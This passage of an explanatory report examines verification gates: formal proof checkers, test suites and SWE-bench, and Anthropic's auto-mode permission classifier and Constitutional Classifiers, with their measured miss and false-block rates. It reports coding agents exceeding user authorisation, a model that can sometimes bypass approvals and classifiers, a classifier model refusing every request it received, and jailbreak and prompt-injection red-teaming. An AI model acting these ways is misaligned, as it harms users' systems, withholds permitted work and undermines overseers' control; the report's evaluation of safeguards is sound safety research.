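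Even when the formal theorem matches the written one, the proofs may differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The formal proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Understanding a proof also takes separate work. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof leaves thirteen steps unproved in conventional mathematical language, although the Lean version proves them all.

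### When the checker has a bug

The kernel can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. A week-old version of nanoda checked that part but had an unrelated bug, which the false proof also exploited. De Moura and colleagues issued a fix an hour after someone reported the problem.

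Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as evidence against relying on second checkers, and knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura argues that the second check still helped, because fooling both programs took two different bugs. The second check failed because the copy of nanoda was out of date; its bug had been fixed a week before the kernel bug was reported. That supports using several current checkers, but it isn't an example of a second checker catching an error that a kernel had missed.

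Lean's developers have since added con-leche, a checker that comes with its own proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler could still break the running program, so the developers translated con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

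Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision and also helped find the Riemann proof. That overlap matters less because Lean's official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof. The case shows that this kind of check can handle millions of lines that no person has read. It can't be used to estimate how often the checkers miss errors, because a correct proof contains no errors.

### Test suites as specifications

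The Riemann hypothesis was unusually well suited to a pass-or-fail check because the main question was whether one precise statement is true. A bug fix has to meet many more requirements, and a software project's tests cover only some of them.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that enforces the $500 cap on transfers and supplies three tests.

| Already sent today | Proposed transfer | Expected decision |
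|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400 | Allow |
| $300 | $150 | Allow |
| $300 | $250 | Block |

A function that blocks any transfer of $200 or more to someone already paid that day passes all three tests. But it also allows a $150 transfer after earlier transfers totaling $450, which breaks the $500 cap, and blocks a $200 transfer after earlier transfers totaling $300, which is within the cap. With whole-dollar totals from 0 to 500 and transfers from 1 to 500, there are 250,500 possible cases, and the tests cover three of them. A proof that the function allows a transfer exactly when the new total is at most $500 would cover every case.

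SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding models, relies on tests of this kind. According to Epoch AI, a model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch. One set of tests checks whether the patch fixes the problem, and another checks whether it breaks features that worked before.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed these tests. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed code changes.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Many of the rejections were for functional errors, including failure to fix the underlying problem, rather than style.

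METR adjusted the result for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, but the sample covers only three projects. The patches came from models of mid-2024 to late 2025, which could not revise their work after a review. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what models can do, and newer models may do better. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) reports that AI-written fixes to one open-source project went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year, although this is one maintainer's impression.

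In a larger experiment, *SWE-Gate* (Li, September 2026) tested requirements that ordinary tests leave out. Li took reviewers' comments on real code changes, turned them into requirements with their own tests, and built 303 repair tasks around them from 75 Python projects. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34%) broke the reviewers' requirements. Li designed every task around such a requirement, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often ordinary patches fail review. The experiment shows that some of what reviewers want can be written down and tested once somebody has noticed that it is missing.

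Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) criticises tests in that benchmark, the human-screened version of SWE-bench, as too narrow or too wide. A test may be too narrow because it accepts only one way of writing a fix when others work equally well. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but five months later OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

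### Measuring what a check misses

Engineers can estimate a check's miss rate by deliberately damaging finished work and counting how often it still passes. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this in *Bounded Loops* with hand-written checks that determine whether an agent has completed a task. In code that had already passed review and shipped, they found 47 checks that passed when the thing they were meant to examine was absent. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to the series of court reports it was written to recognize, so it never examined invented cases in other series.

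After repairs, the checks caught all 209 damaged versions, which puts the miss rate at no more than 1.8% with 95% confidence. But the researchers had used the same collection of damaged work to guide the repairs. When they froze the checks and damaged the work in new ways, the miss rate was 23.3%. A test suite that catches every known fault may therefore still miss many others.

### Acceptance by replay

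The exact-replay test that protected the humanoid robots' old successes can also screen ordinary programs. *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes software from the company RightNow AI that replaces parts of a language-model agent with cheaper programs. The software records the agent's inputs and outputs, builds a candidate program, and replays every distinct recorded input through it. By default, each output must match the recorded one exactly.

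A program for sorting support tickets matched the agent on all 40 inputs. The gate rejected a program for assigning priorities because the agent had given different answers to the same input in three cases, so no program could match all its answers. For summaries, a language model judged whether the meaning matched, and the gate rejected a candidate that matched the agent on only 17 of 40 inputs.

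Replay covers only recorded inputs, so AUTO compares the wording of each new input with them and sends unfamiliar ones back to the original agent. In a test where new kinds of ticket appeared over time, 48.9% of the programs' answers were wrong, with no error message, when this comparison was set loosely. The replay gate had worked as designed, but the system was using the programs on inputs to which the record no longer applied.

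### Acceptance by proved equivalence

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) accept a learned program only after proving that it gives the right answer for every input in a defined domain. The programs are small neural networks that learn rules for answering questions about families and graphs, such as whether one person is another's uncle or whether a path of at most six links connects two points. The training examples have 10 to 40 objects, but the proof covers any finite number of objects.

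The gate first extracts a logical formula from the network and proves that the two always agree. For the rule "has a father", it calculates that the network's output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. The network answers "yes" when the output is zero or more, so it answers "yes" for everyone with a father in the data and "no" for everyone else. The gate then tries to prove that the extracted formula is equivalent to the target rule, and either finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or fails to decide.

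The researchers ran training ten times on each of ten main tasks, each time from a different random starting point. The table shows four of those tasks and the total for all ten tasks.

| Task | Proved correct | Counterexample found | Undecided | No errors on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Path of at most six links | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
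| Exactly two outgoing links | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| All ten main tasks | 74 | 13 | 13 | 79 |

Ordinary testing would have accepted 79 programs, five more than the proof gate. The proof check left at least three of those five undecided, so the gate may have blocked correct programs. The totals don't show whether any program that passed the tests was wrong. In this experiment, the proofs added certainty about inputs of every size, but there is no clear evidence that they caught errors the tests had missed. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results.

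A proof of equivalence fixes both bounds of the specification, since the program must answer "yes" wherever the target rule does and nowhere else. Unlike Necula's useless filter, a program that always answers "no" cannot pass. The proof requires somebody to have the complete rule already. Hara and Watanabe supplied it because they were studying how networks learn. An engineer who had such a rule could often run it directly and would not need the learned program.

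## Records from gates in everyday use

Nobody has a complete rule for what a coding agent may do on a user's computer, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands and file changes one by one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that some stopped paying close attention over time. A newer setting, auto mode, gives most of these decisions to a learned judge. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says auto mode has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, so this gate is now in everyday use.

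### A permission check in two stages

Fixed rules settle many of the agent's calls, and a classifier judges the rest. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own actions, and it removes the tool results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

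A fast filter first allows or flags each call, with instructions to block when in doubt. Only flagged calls go to a slower check, in which the model reasons about the same material before deciding. If this check also blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision returns to the user.

Anthropic published error rates for this design in March 2026. The 52 "overeager" actions are real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help.

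| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release calls that the filter has flagged, so it lowers the false-block rate and raises the miss rate. Among the 10,000 calls from Anthropic's own employees, it cut false blocks from about 850 to 40. Among the 52 dangerous actions, it raised misses to nine. (No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.) In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but had wrongly taken something the user said as consent to the action.

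The classifier missed 9 of the 52 real dangerous actions, or 17%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The larger samples give much narrower intervals, 0.3 to 0.5% for false blocks and 4.4 to 7.3% for synthetic leaks. To estimate the 17% rate to within 5 percentage points either way, Anthropic would need about 217 real cases, each of which requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice.

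The way the 52 cases were selected matters more than their number. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to overlook the same actions that people overlook, its true miss rate is higher than 17%, and a larger sample collected the same way would not reveal it.

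### Comparison with human approval

Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they do object when they read something closely.

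The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired and paid. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Once per session, a permission request showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the answer. The classifier judged the same commands. The following table uses the published counts, which are consistent with one another.

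| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89.0%. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more of them. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

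A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but the experiment compares the classifier with approval by inattentive testers. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Anthropic doesn't report the experiment's false-block rate or the number of different commands. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If the vendor used only a few commands, the 937 blocks are repeated verdicts on a few cases, and the 89% is less certain than it looks.

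Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so part of the difference may come from the type of work rather than the gate. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and users who follow that advice bring the most dangerous work into the manual group.

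Two outside companies tested the classifier against deliberate attacks by arrangement with Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The 2% figure is a regression rate, which few of the replacement tests for learned components provide.

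Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That result shows little about the gate, because only 0.09% of attempts, or about two in 2,160, succeeded without it. A gate's effect is easier to see in a competing product in the same test. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without a gate, and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's own automatic reviewer switched on.

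### Stress tests with ambiguous requests

The independent evidence looks much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for a certain ticket on a cluster that also holds similar jobs the agent must not touch. An answer key listed the permitted targets for each request. A Claude model labelled the agent's actions by comparing them with the key, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

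The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the key permitted, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%. On the 160 actions that the classifier itself judged, it missed 70.3% of the violations and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions. Switching the gate on raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, a gain of four tasks out of 128.

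Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the workload and see no contradiction. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study, shows how the workload has this effect. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 violations (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%). With so few cases, the interval for the miss rate runs from about 35% to 72%, so it is unclear whether the classifier had improved since April.

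Yang and colleagues then examined what a checker would have needed to know, and found that 132 of the three agents' 143 violations broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, a user asks for the deletion of old files from a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request never mentions ownership. They added one sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and component, and reran each product's checker on the same recorded actions.

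| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell at once, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. The original requests lacked the information the checkers needed to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones, and the checkers blocked the two at rates that did not differ significantly. Once the limits were written down, the checkers' task was to compare an action with a declared specification.

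The missing rules only partly explain why Claude Code's classifier allowed these actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, it should have blocked many of these actions even without knowing who owned the files. But it would also have had to block authorised actions whenever the agent had correctly inferred the target, which would have interrupted users constantly.

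A stronger model did not solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24 violations, but Opus 5.5 had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. The classifier's verdicts also vary from run to run. With the standard model, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 violations on three occasions.

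The written limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside the limits in 384 runs. But these limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas users who write their own will leave things out.

A single gate can produce all of these rates. Suppose it misses 5% of the violations that are plainly dangerous and 80% of those that depend on an unstated limit. If a share s of the test cases are of the latter kind, the measured miss rate is

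0.05 · (1 − s) + 0.80 · s.

This is 17% when s = 16% and 80% when s = 100%. The false-block rate shifts similarly. Most calls in ordinary coding are far from a boundary, so a gate can allow nearly all of them, whereas almost every permitted target in the stress tests is close to a forbidden one. The 0.4% is therefore the better estimate of how often the gate interrupts routine work, while the stress tests better show what happens when a user asks an agent to tidy up a shared system without saying who owns what.

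### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's other long-running gate checks conversations. It is meant to stop Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even when users try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's training. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions in a field.

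The gate described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude generates many example questions and answers for each kind, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. The constitution is a declared specification, but the running gate applies only what the classifiers learned from the examples, so revising a rule means generating new examples and training again.

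The 2025 version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get eight forbidden answers. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. By the end of the seventh, four had obtained all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

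Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system to judge each answer together with the question that led to it. Every exchange is first checked by a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its answer, so the check adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Combining the two worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other.

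The table shows the system at each stage. A "serious weakness" is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Answers judged with their questions | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
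| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system is clearly much cheaper to run. If the previous generation still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new system would add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. But their table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the reduction about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less often than the final one.

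The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. As in the shadow runs of robot skills, the new system judged live traffic, but its judgments had no effect. The run is strong evidence of how often the system would fire, since nobody selected the queries, but it does not show how users would have reacted to the refusals.

To find misses, the researchers relied on testers who tried to cause them. In about 1,736 hours and roughly 198,000 attempts against the final system, the testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Testing of the previous generation had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally weak and all attempts were independent, the new one would still do this well about 15% of the time, so the lower rate could be due to chance. Skilled testers outside the paid programme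 also found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, although the programme had found none. When a bounty programme finds no attack, the result is therefore evidence about how much effort an attack requires, and weaker evidence that no attack exists.

### Wider rules for the Claude Fable models

In June 2026 Anthropic extended these classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, to also cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests in Fable's place, so users whose requests were wrongly flagged got a weaker answer instead of none. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, which counts queries. At 0.05% per query, a gate would trigger in about 5% of 100-query sessions.

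Many of the false blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gains nothing dangerous. After researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

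Later updates instead made the safeguards intervene less often. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier reduced the biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per Claude Code session.

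The announcement of Fable 5.1 also describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, which is different from a reduction in interventions. Part of the drop in interventions came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not, so some requests that the old gate correctly blocked are now permitted. A count of interventions therefore can't show how much of the drop came from a more accurate judge and how much from more permissive rules. Anthropic still expected the safeguards of Fable 5.1 to trigger more often than those of Opus 5, because it had again chosen a wider margin.

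Frequent changes of this kind also limit how long any measurement stays useful. Outside evaluators had trouble testing Fable 5 because the classifiers intervened in their tests. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score taken with the classifiers on can go out of date, since Anthropic can retune them at any time.

### Reading an operator's log

Customers' counts of denials also don't show how many were correct. Gusto, a software company, found an auto-mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure is consistent with that explanation, but Gusto could see the same rate if every denial were a mistake. With a false-block rate of 0.4% per call and independent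 errors, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial.

Someone has to look at the denied calls to tell the two apart. Vorwerck interviewed a Gusto engineer who had checked the few denials in his own work and found them justified. Anthropic describes three denials from inside the company, including one that stopped a mass deletion that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors. These cases show that the gate sometimes prevents real damage, but they are the kind a company would choose to publish, and they don't show how often this happens.

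Operators can review denials because there are few of them and each is on record. This puts them in a good position to measure real false blocks, along with volume, cost and delay, which no benchmark reproduces. Outsiders rarely see this traffic. Nearly all the field figures for these two gates come from Anthropic, which built the gates, sells the products they guard and decides which results to publish. It did publish its own 17% miss rate, and its tests of Fable 5.1 found that the model "can still sometimes bypass approvals and auto-mode classifiers". An action that bypasses a gate may leave no verdict in the gate's log.

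An operator could estimate how many violations the gate allowed by drawing allowed calls at random and having experts examine them. If the experts examined about 30,000 calls and found no violations, the operator could be 95% confident, by the same rule as for failure-free flight hours, that fewer than one allowed call in 10,000 is a violation. At a minute per call, this would take 500 hours, less than a third of the time that testers spent attacking the 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers. The experts would have to be far more attentive than the paid testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown.
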